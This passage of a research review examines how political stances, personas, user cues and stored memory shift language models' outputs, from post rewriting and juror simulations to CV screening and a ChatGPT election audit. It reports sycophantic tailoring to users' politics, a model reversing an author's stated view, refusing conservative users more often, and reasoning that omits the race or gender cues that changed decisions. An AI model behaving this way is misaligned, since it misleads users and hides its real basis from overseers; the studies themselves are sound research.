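| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some of these reversals are real. For example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one that ended with #ProChoice. The new post misstates its author's view, which goes beyond slanted wording. Other reversals may be classifier errors, since the classifiers were right on about 82% to 92% of the original posts, depending on the topic.

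The general pull may also come partly from tone. Improving an angry post tends to make it more positive, and the classifiers may label a positive post as supportive. Among posts that stayed on the same side, Gemma shifted opinions in favour of every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a left-wing bias would not do.

To check their method, Tsirtsis and colleagues added political prefixes to Gemma's system prompt. The seven versions ranged from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", with milder versions and no prefix in between. As the prefix became more liberal, the rewritten posts became more favourable to traditionally liberal topics and to Clinton, and less favourable to Trump. With more conservative prefixes, the slant in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

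A general preference for positive language can't explain opposite trends for Clinton and Trump. An arbitrary extra sentence might change the results, but it probably wouldn't put seven versions in political order. Both patterns are good evidence that the content of the stance affected the rewriting.

This experiment is also closer to spillover than most persona experiments, because the system prompt told the model to preserve the user's meaning, and holding conservative views is no reason to change what someone else's post says. But the stance was still in the prompt while the model did the task, and only one fairly small model was tested with the prefixes. Putting the same seven sentences in an earlier, completed task would show how much of the trend depends on a standing instruction.

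Small slants could matter more on a social network, where people respond to one another's rewritten posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled this mathematically. In the simplest version, everyone uses the same AI and has equal influence overall, and the eventual shift in average opinion is

shift = (1 − λ) / (1 − *m*(1 − λ)) × initial slant

Here λ is the weight people give to their original opinion, and *m* is the fraction of the difference between two opinions that remains after rewriting. If λ is 0.2 and *m* is 0.9, the shift is almost three times the initial slant. If λ rises to 0.5, the shift is slightly smaller than the slant. The formula shows how amplification could happen, but real users can also edit or reject what the model writes.

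### Effects on readers

A slanted summary can change readers' opinions even if its facts are right. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries were either Wikipedia's or one of three versions written by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

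| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The comparison with Wikipedia reflects both political slant and any other differences between GPT-4o's writing and an encyclopedia's. The 0.31-point difference between the liberal and conservative versions is a better measure of the stance's effect, because the same model wrote both. Compared with the default version, the conservative stance moved readers about twice as far as the liberal one, because the default summaries already leaned left and the liberal stance had less to change.

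The liberal summaries had similar effects on liberal, moderate and conservative readers, about 0.2 points in each group. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that a conservative prompt may conflict with the model's leanings and produce a less persuasive text. Readers may also be more open to arguments from their own side, though that wouldn't explain why the liberal summaries affected conservatives.

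*AI's hidden bias*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, includes a comment that the effects are "modest" but could compound for people who often use chatbots for factual information. The experiment didn't test repeated use. It also used only two events, both protests associated with the left, although GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events also leaned liberal.

The experiment also does not show whether readers responded to what the summaries left out or to how they worded the rest. To find out, researchers could have the model change only the wording in one set of summaries, keeping the same facts in the same order. A second set could keep Wikipedia's sentences word for word and change only which ones appear.

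## Hiring and other assessments of people

No published experiment appears to have given a model a political stance and then had it rate job applicants, essays, loan applicants or defendants without any political cues. The neutral-face ratings are similar, but ChatGPT had only read the articles, and left-wing and right-wing ones had nearly the same effect. In the closest study where models were told to take a stance, they simulated jurors, and the defendants had politically loaded backgrounds. Hiring research shows that background text can change how models treat applicants of different races and genders, and that a change that is clear in scores can disappear in yes-or-no decisions.

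### Jurors with an ideology score

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, act as jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. Twelve jurors judged each case, with ideology scores spread evenly from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Given a juror's profile in the system prompt, the model chose the most serious charge it found the defendant guilty of, or acquitted. A human expert had rated the severity of each charge on a scale up to 15, with an acquittal counted as 0.

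Models playing conservative jurors gave harsher verdicts than those playing neutral jurors, who were in turn harsher than liberal ones. This trend held across the models, and the strongly conservative jurors were always the harshest. A standing political persona can therefore change how a model judges a person.

It is less clear that the ideology score caused the difference, because each score came with a detailed character profile. One juror with a score of +3 is a 28-year-old law firm assistant who has attended Black Lives Matter protests and is described as likely to emphasise defendants' rights. A model that is lenient in this role may just be following the description of her views on defendants' rights.

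The defendants weren't neutral either. GPT-5.4 wrote two for each case, one matching a stereotype that might win sympathy from people of a particular ideology and one contradicting it. Each defendant had an affinity score from −5 (most likely to appeal to conservatives) to +5 (most likely to appeal to liberals). Wu multiplied the two scores:

background fit = juror's ideology × defendant's affinity

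A juror at +3 and a defendant at −4 have a fit of −12, a strong mismatch. Jurors were generally harsher on mismatched defendants and more lenient towards matched ones. In most models, a good fit also made a defendant's courtroom statement more effective.

If a defendant's affinity is zero, the fit is zero whatever the juror's ideology. Comparing conservative and liberal jurors' judgments of only those defendants would come close to the missing experiment. Wu has published the data, so someone could try this now if it includes enough such defendants.

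Even then, a harsher verdict wouldn't necessarily be an error. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, treats some ideological differences between judges as preferences about which mistakes to risk. A conservative judge may accept jailing more people who would not have reoffended to release fewer who would, and a progressive judge may prefer the opposite, so the two could agree on every fact and still decide differently. But ideology can also distort how judges weigh evidence. Researchers could look for this in a model by asking each juror for both a verdict and the probability that the defendant committed the act. If ideology changes the verdicts but not the probabilities, the jurors differ only in how much proof they require.

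*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives a similar hint, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Conservative personas tended to favour people of higher social status, and progressive personas did the opposite. The persona's politics therefore affected choices between people whose own politics were unknown. However, the choices in these dilemmas are moral preferences, whereas a CV score is supposed to measure suitability for a job.

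### When the candidate expresses the attitude

The best-known human experiment on partisan selection is by Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood, in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines* (2015). They asked Americans to choose between two high-school students for a scholarship. In the political version, one student's CV mentioned a club for young Democrats and the other student's mentioned a club for young Republicans. About 80% of partisans chose the student from their own party, and they often did so even when the other student had better grades.

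That experiment concerns the candidate's politics, not spillover from an earlier prompt, so it can't show how much writing a partisan speech would change the score a model later gives a CV with no sign of politics.

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test using attitudes to AI instead of political party. They had a model rewrite the introductory paragraph of each of 566 public CVs in four ways, so that the candidate trusted AI, used it without expressing a view, didn't mention it, or was sceptical of it. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed checking and human oversight. Seven models then chose between versions of the same CV, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives wins minus losses as a percentage of all comparisons, so with no ties a score of 50 means the first version won 75% of the time.

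| Model | Trusting v. neutral | Trusting v. no mention | Trusting v. sceptical | No mention v. sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 55 | 51 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 81 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 34 | 55 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 51 | 56 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 17 | 42 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2 | 33 | 45 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 60 | 53 | 21 |

The penalty for sceptics is the most consistent result. A preference for candidates who mention AI could partly be a reasonable guess about their skills. Such a guess doesn't explain why sceptics lost to candidates who never mentioned AI, since the sceptics were described as familiar with it.

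These scores come from choices between otherwise equal CVs, where even a slight preference can decide the outcome. When Mao and colleagues compared candidates whose qualifications differed, those differences limited the effect. Standard debiasing prompts helped only partly, while a prompt that made the model separate merit from attitude worked better.

The same study also gave the attitudes to the evaluators. GPT-4o played company boards voting on business proposals, some of which contained a fatal flaw such as inconsistent arithmetic. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. The boards' attitudes were relevant to some proposals, which would have handed decisions to AI, but the published percentages imply a large gap even for flawed proposals about ordinary operations (about 72% versus 17%).

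There are more ordinary explanations for this result than a stance on one subject affecting judgments about another. The sceptical persona valued verification, which helps in finding flaws. Every board also read an analysis by an AI adviser, so its attitude to AI affected how far it should rely on that analysis. There also seem to have been only 18 flawed proposals about ordinary operations, each shown under two labels.

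### Company descriptions and anti-bias instructions

Context can also change hiring decisions when the evaluator has no particular attitude. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signals of race or gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed account of fair hiring. In simple prompts these instructions worked, and the racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models.

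Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the settings, the largest gap was 12 points, and the gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

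The apparent politics of the company description is a poor explanation for the direction of the gap. Meta's description praises diversity, but removing those phrases left the gap about as large, and the descriptions of General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Testing a description of equal length about something unrelated to the company would help show whether any added detail has this effect.

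Having the three commercial models reason before answering removed the gap in the Meta setting. The gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. Political spillover would probably be just as hard to detect by reading a model's explanations.

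What did work was editing the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about each group and used the difference between the averages to define a direction *u*. They also found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. While the model read a CV, they replaced each activation *v* with

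*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along *u*. If the groups average 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and an activation at 5 moves to 4 while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. This cut the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, three of the models lost about 1 point or less and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. The method needs access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it on GPT-4o or Claude. It also removes information about the candidate, not a stance held by the evaluator.

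These results suggest a better way to look for political spillover in hiring. A partisan framing might leave the average decision unchanged but alter the gap between groups. With L and R for a left-wing and a right-wing framing, that change is

[P(interview | Black, L) − P(interview | white, L)] − [P(interview | Black, R) − P(interview | white, R)]

Suppose a model interviews 44% of Black and 40% of white candidates after the left-wing text, and 41% and 43% after the right-wing text. With equal numbers in each group, the overall rate is 42% both times, but the gap between the groups changes by 6 points.

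Studies should compare two political framings with each other, because non-political roles can also change a model's judgments. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The estimates averaged about 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, partly because those versions also contained more stereotypically masculine descriptions. Changing the model's role from a regular recruiter to a senior HR expert, neither of which is political, widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others. So if a model told to act as a "Republican recruiter" gives different judgments from a model with no persona, the word "recruiter" might be responsible.

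*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) offers only weak evidence. An early GPT model scored women higher than men, and the gap was larger when the applicants came from Democratic states. The sample covered five states, which differ in much besides politics, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

Newer models may be less biased, at least in simple tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and three other models on job applications, loan files and medical emergencies that differed only in the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. They used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found little bias with such prompts, so the two results don't conflict. Vohra and Ravikiran cite work by Gao and colleagues (2026) in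 which the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models, so an old result may not give even the right direction for a new model.

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed models identical applications side by side under different names. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all of these applications as tied, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. Tests for spillover could avoid prompting these ties by presenting each application in a separate conversation.

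### Relevant facts should matter and irrelevant ones should not

A model could pass every bias test by giving all CVs the same score, but it would be useless for hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for both criterion validity, which means that relevant qualifications affect the choice, and discriminant validity, which means that irrelevant characteristics do not.

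To know the right answer in advance, they wrote CVs from real job advertisements. Let *R*(*c*) be the set of candidate *c*'s attributes that are relevant to the job. Then

- if *R*(*c*) contains everything in *R*(*c*′) and more, the model should choose *c*
- if *R*(*c*) = *R*(*c*′), it should decline to choose

Under these rules, an accountant with a required certificate should rank above an otherwise identical one without it, but changing a candidate's name should make no difference. The rules don't determine who should rank higher when each candidate has something the other lacks, which is common in real hiring.

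Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs, and larger, newer models generally did better. On equal pairs, models often chose someone when they should have declined. Some of these choices may not reflect race or gender, because the two CVs in an equal pair were also worded differently. If a system must always choose, each group should win about half of the equal pairs for the result to be fair.

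Both tests would be useful for studying spillover if political text were added earlier in the conversation as another irrelevant factor. A partisan essay might make a model favour one group, which the equal pairs would reveal. It might also make the model worse at recognising the stronger candidate, which only the unequal pairs would reveal. Switching tasks similarly made some older models worse at algebra questions.

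### Scores and shortlists

The form of the answer can determine whether a change is visible. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a CV for each of 14 jobs. They asked four models for a score from 0 to 100 and, separately, for a decision to shortlist or reject, with 20 runs for each version. They also found the score that best separated each model's acceptances from its rejections.

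| Model | Jobs where the average score fell | Jobs where shortlisting became less frequent | Best-fitting cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 93% | 36% | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 86% | 73 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 100% | 14% | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 79% | 73 |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but this was still above the model's cutoff of about 53, and it shortlisted the weaker CV every time. The shortlists of the two models with low cutoffs changed least often.

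This evidence concerns qualifications rather than bias, but the same arithmetic would apply to a political effect. Suppose 1,000 CVs have scores spread evenly between 50 and 90, the cutoff is 73, and a partisan essay lowers every score by 2 points. Only the CVs less than 2 points above the cutoff, about 50 of them, would be newly rejected. Measuring scores would therefore show an effect on every applicant, but measuring decisions would show an effect on only 5%. If every CV scored well above the cutoff, no decisions would change.

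Vohra and Ravikiran tested directly whether the answer format changes the conclusion about racial bias. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on a scale from 1 to 5, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The difference in yes-or-no decisions was −0.2 percentage points, and rankings showed no clear difference. The formats therefore did not lead to opposite conclusions in these models, though a rating could still detect an effect too small to change many decisions.

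Scores can vary a lot for no apparent reason. Roy and colleagues added Indian surnames to the CVs and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with protected castes and other surnames. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one engineering CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other pairs differed in the opposite direction. So if one applicant's score dropped 23 points after a partisan prompt, that drop alone would be no evidence of political bias.

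## Long conversations, stored memory and what users reveal

A model's answers to political questions change when its context includes information about the user's politics or long political texts. The changes are often large in laboratory tests, but in the one study of real ChatGPT accounts, stored memory moved answers towards the user's party by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of these studies measure answers to political or moral questions, so they are weak evidence about unrelated tasks such as judging CVs or doing arithmetic.

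### Ten rounds of debate, or a very long read

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a long task, and then asked the question again. The models had no persona.

GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers after ten rounds of debate with another model. The debates covered moral dilemmas, based on principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice*, and requests that one model would fulfil and the other would refuse on safety grounds. They weren't about party politics. When the other model used a set persuasion technique instead, such as supplying relevant facts, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% after debate and at most 29.3% after persuasion.

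Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political survey questions after only reading texts by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive. The texts ran to as many as 80,000 words. For each of the 51 questions, the model had to support or oppose a proposal on a subject such as gun control or single-use plastics. In another version, a research agent built on the model searched the web for its own material.

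Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available tool or action implied a political position. Choosing a vegan restaurant, for example, implies some support for veganism. The table shows how often the answers and the choices changed.

| Model | Reading: answers | Reading: choices | Research: answers | Research: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
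| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

Changes in the models' choices only loosely matched changes in their stated beliefs. Gemini changed its choices about twice as often as its stated beliefs, while GPT-5, after persuasion, changed 43.3% of its choices and 72.7% of its stated beliefs. The totals also don't show whether a model that changed its stated belief about gun control was the one that chose differently in the gun-control task.

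An answer counts as changed here if the second answer differs from the first. A model that guessed both times would change half its answers even if the text had no influence, and the main results don't report how often answers change when the question is just asked twice. The direction of the changes gives a rough idea of how many are noise. Grok 4's share of conservative answers rose by 2.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 15.2 points after progressive ones, an average movement of 8.7 points towards the text. If 27.2 of every 100 answers changed, then about 18 moved towards the text and 9 moved away from it. For Claude Sonnet 4, which moved 4.5 points towards the text in both cases, the figures are about 11 and 7. A model might occasionally react against what it has read, but most of the movement away is probably noise, and the movement towards the text must include a similar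 amount.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether texts still changed the model's answers after the sentences most closely related to each survey question were removed. On ten selected topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, and it still did so with the 200 most relevant sentences removed. The researchers conclude that a text's general slant matters more than its specific statements on the topic. If so, a text about one subject could affect answers about another. But an 80,000-word text has roughly 4,000 sentences, so the remaining sentences could easily make the same argument in other words. The 90% is also so far above Grok's usual rate that these topics can't be typical.

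### Users who change their minds

A user's views may also change over long use, which raises a different problem. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether models track these changes. It has 2,400 series of conversations, each with 10 to 50 sessions at least a simulated day apart, and a quarter of the series concern politics. Across sessions, the user may keep a view, revise it after seeing new evidence, or contradict an earlier statement. Some conversations are designed to reveal whether the model nudges the user.

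Human annotators scored the user's beliefs after each session from −1 to 1. For a single belief, and apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the accuracy of the model's update after new evidence is

accuracy = 1 − |*b̂*ₜ − *b*ₜ| / |*b*ₜ₋₁ − *b*ₜ|

where *b*ₜ is the user's belief now, *b*ₜ₋₁ the belief before, and *b̂*ₜ the model's estimate. Suppose a user's trust in elections rises from −0.5 to 0.3. A model that puts it at 0.1 scores 0.75, and a model that still puts it at −0.5 scores 0.

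Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long superseded. Models that personalised strongly tended to drift along with the user, while models that stuck to facts missed genuine changes of mind. The benchmark measures only a model's picture of the user, so it can't directly detect spillover into other judgments. It does identify a possible memory failure, in which a model keeps tailoring its answers to a view the user gave up weeks ago.

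### Biographies, loaded words and loaded premises

Users also reveal their politics without trying to persuade anyone. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of cue on ten models and ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They registered their predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to try many prompts and report only the ones that work.

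For the first cue, they changed only the politically loaded words in a question, for example using "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. On a five-point scale of support, answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Among the seven open models, the change in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs. The three proprietary models averaged 4.2%, but they differed widely. With multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

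The second cue was a premise, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. The average difference was larger, at 1.14 points, but part of it may not reflect a change of position. In the multiple-choice version, the model rated its agreement with a separate statement for each side, and the researchers reversed the scores for one side. The two statements can both be true, so a model might rate each of them 4. After the reversal, those ratings become 4 and 2, a two-point difference even though the model's position is the same. The loaded words are better evidence because the underlying question stayed the same in that test.

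The third cue was a short biography of the user, placed before an ordinary survey question. The researchers combined different ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education into 2,700 profiles. Answers for a liberal user and a conservative one differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and up to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Race, gender, age and education, which a pollster might use to guess someone's politics, hardly changed the answers, although the researchers had registered a prediction that they would matter.

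Refusals complicate the proprietary models' results. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first declined 17.9% of the biography questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59%, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. Refusing conservatives more often than liberals is also unequal treatment, but an average of the answers doesn't capture it.

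### Who the user is and what the user argues

A biography that says "liberal" gives the user's identity but not their opinion on the question. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two independently. Thirteen models commented on 450 invented news items, each containing evidence for both the left and the right. The prompt included a description of the user as a member of one of nine American political groups, a first-person argument with no clues to the writer's identity, both, or neither. Three models, two of them among the thirteen, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

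The gap between a model's average shift to the right and its average shift to the left shows how easily each cue moved it:

| Model | Gap from identity alone | Gap from opinion alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Across the thirteen models, those that followed the user's identity more tended to follow the user's stated opinions less (a rank correlation of −0.76). Kimi moved away from the user's argument, leaning left when the user argued for the right. It would have appeared unusually independent on a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions.

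Together, the two cues moved models by 3.8 to 7.1 points on average, while their separate effects added up to between 6.6 and 10.5 points. In some cases, models moved in the direction the label suggested even though the user had argued the opposite. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost seven points to the right.

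The prompt may explain some of this. It described the model as "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below" and asked for an opinion on the news item. A model could reasonably interpret that as a request to tailor the opinion to the user. The prompt also barred the model from mentioning the user's social category, so it could not openly tie any tailoring to that category. The identity effects are therefore probably larger than they would be for a user who mentions their politics in passing and then asks for something else.

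Fu and colleagues also gave five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The persona explained about 11% to 25% of the variation in the comments' political position, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the comments moved from the model's starting point. An operator who gives an assistant a centrist persona may get more centrist answers on average, but conservative and progressive users would still pull the answers about as far apart as they would without it.

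### Sycophancy as an explanation

Sycophancy fits the biography results well. The model answers the same survey question more liberally for a liberal user, and the user's stated ideology, the clearest clue to what they would like to hear, has by far the largest effect. The effects of identity labels also fit, if the model first infers what a person with that identity would think.

The idea that a model infers the user's politics fits the other results less well. Nobody in the reading experiment expressed a view, though a model might treat the choice of reading material as a hint. A loaded phrase like "illegal immigrants" suggests something about the person asking, but it also appears more often in conservative writing, and a model might follow that association without inferring anything about the user. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say their design can't identify the cause.

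The two explanations lead to different predictions for unrelated tasks. A sycophantic model can give a conservative user a typically conservative opinion on gun control, but an ordinary accountant's CV offers no clue about which score that user would want. If sycophancy is the cause, judgments on non-political work should therefore shift little or not at all, unless the model has learned a stereotype such as that conservatives prefer strict grading. If the cause is an association between political text and a harsh or alarmed tone, the CV's score could still change.

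Sycophancy can also be hard to notice. Fu and colleagues had the judging models check whether each comment left out one side's facts. The models flagged 9% of comments with no cue, 28% after a stated opinion and 20% after an identity label alone. A user whose politics the model has only inferred has less reason to suspect flattery than one who has argued for a position and then gets an answer that agrees.

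### Political views in ChatGPT's memory

All the experiments so far put the cue in the same conversation as the question. ChatGPT can also store notes about a user and use them in later chats. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether political views stored this way affect answers on other subjects.

The researchers opened three new accounts with GPT-4o. One account acquired memories of Republican views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, and another acquired memories of Democratic views. The third had memory switched off, and they used it both as the neutral comparison and to test custom instructions, which are notes that users write in their settings for ChatGPT to consider in every chat. They did not name a party in any account. They then asked eight questions on other topics, each in a new chat.

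Getting ChatGPT to store the views in its memory was harder than expected. It saved nothing when the researchers repeated the statements ten times, so they discussed each view at length. On the Democratic account, ChatGPT saved a note beginning "Strongly supports abortion rights" only after eight messages about abortion. It then stored one-line statements about guns and diversity programmes immediately.

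The answers followed the stored views. Answers for the Republican accounts mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while "democracy" and "global" were more common in answers for the Democratic accounts. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. The neutral answers were closest to those under Democratic custom instructions, which suggests that the Republican notes shifted the answers further from neutral.

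This study is some of the most relevant evidence on spillover from memory, because the stance came from a finished conversation and the later questions were about other subjects. But it is qualitative, with one remembered account per party, and GPT-4o is obsolete. The researchers also chose the eight questions to bring out differences in worldview. Someone's views on abortion and guns are a fair guide to their views on climate policy, so the model may simply have guessed the user's views correctly. The study gives no evidence that the stance would affect a task where politics is irrelevant.

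### Real accounts before the 2026 midterms

The best evidence on everyday use comes from a Princeton audit of ChatGPT just before the US midterm elections, described in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between 31 October and 3 November, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own accounts. The participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, but the researchers did not pass this information to ChatGPT.

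The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about the Senate candidates' positions or the administration's record, such as the effect of tariffs. Others asked for voting advice based on the issue the user cared about most, or for local election news, such as what had happened at a Trump rally in Port Huron. Participants read every answer and could hide any part of it before sharing.

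Two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers together, in random order and without labels showing which ones used memory. An answer that mentioned the user's job or town could still have revealed that it used memory.

Since ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers subtracted the ordinary variation:

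memory effect = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two answers under the same setting

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (*p* < 0.001). The project's summary uses only pairs of memory-off answers for the second term. That version could produce a positive effect even if memory only made answers more variable, without moving them to either side.

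The direction is therefore more informative. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (*p* < 0.05). This is about 0.08 points, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point.

The project describes personalised answers as containing "more partisan slant", but these figures measure how far answers moved, not how far they ended up from neutral. In one of its examples, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on, so memory moved the answer towards the user's party and made it more balanced. In the other, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, and one that scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on.

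The judges found only two open recommendations like that among 576 answers to the voting questions. Both came with memory on, but with two cases there is a one in four chance of that even if memory makes no difference.

According to the audit passage quoted in Tameez's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone overall and think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise. They call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. CITP Blog (2026) reposted the article under the same title nine days later, with the same headline figures.

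Memory affected slant most for questions about news. A good adviser would arguably consider a person's other priorities when they ask how to vote, but what happened at a rally doesn't depend on who is asking, so a shift there is harder to defend as helpful tailoring.

The result is much easier to apply to ordinary users because it comes from real accounts. The memories built up naturally, and the answers came from the product, with its hidden instructions and web search, rather than from a bare model. Each person also served as their own control, so differences in how Republicans and Democrats phrase questions can't explain the effect.

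The researchers couldn't control what the memories contained. A Republican's account might contain political arguments, or it might only show that its owner runs a farm and worries about diesel prices. If those details led ChatGPT to focus on fuel costs, the answer could look Republican to a judge even if ChatGPT had stored nothing about the user's party. Switching memory off removes all the stored information at once, so the audit can't isolate an earlier stance as the cause. It also doesn't remove all personalisation, because ChatGPT may still have access to a user's name and approximate location. The audit was also limited to four days and to people in five states who were willing to install a researcher's extension.

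This effect is much smaller than the laboratory effects. If both parties' answers moved by 0.08 points, the gap between Democrats and Republicans would widen by about 0.16 points, or under 3% of the scale's range. The biographies moved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers 15% of the way across its scale. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but a smaller effect is plausible because a biography states the user's ideology directly above the question, and few real memories are likely to be so explicit.

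### Fading, and tasks outside politics

None of these studies measured whether an effect fades as the conversation moves on to other subjects. Geng and colleagues repeated their questions immediately after the debate or reading, and they list persistence as an open question. When they varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their choices of action kept changing. The other model was arguing throughout, so this is evidence about how an effect builds up rather than how long it lasts.

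Stored memory could keep a stance's influence from fading at all. In a single long chat, an old op-ed gets further from the latest messages and may eventually be cut from the model's context. A note such as "strongly supports abortion rights" can reappear in a new chat months later, without the conversation that produced it. If ChatGPT recorded a debate exercise as the user's own belief, a stance meant for one task could affect every later one. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu showed that stored views can carry over into new chats, but not how long they continue to matter or whether ChatGPT mistakes such exercises for beliefs.

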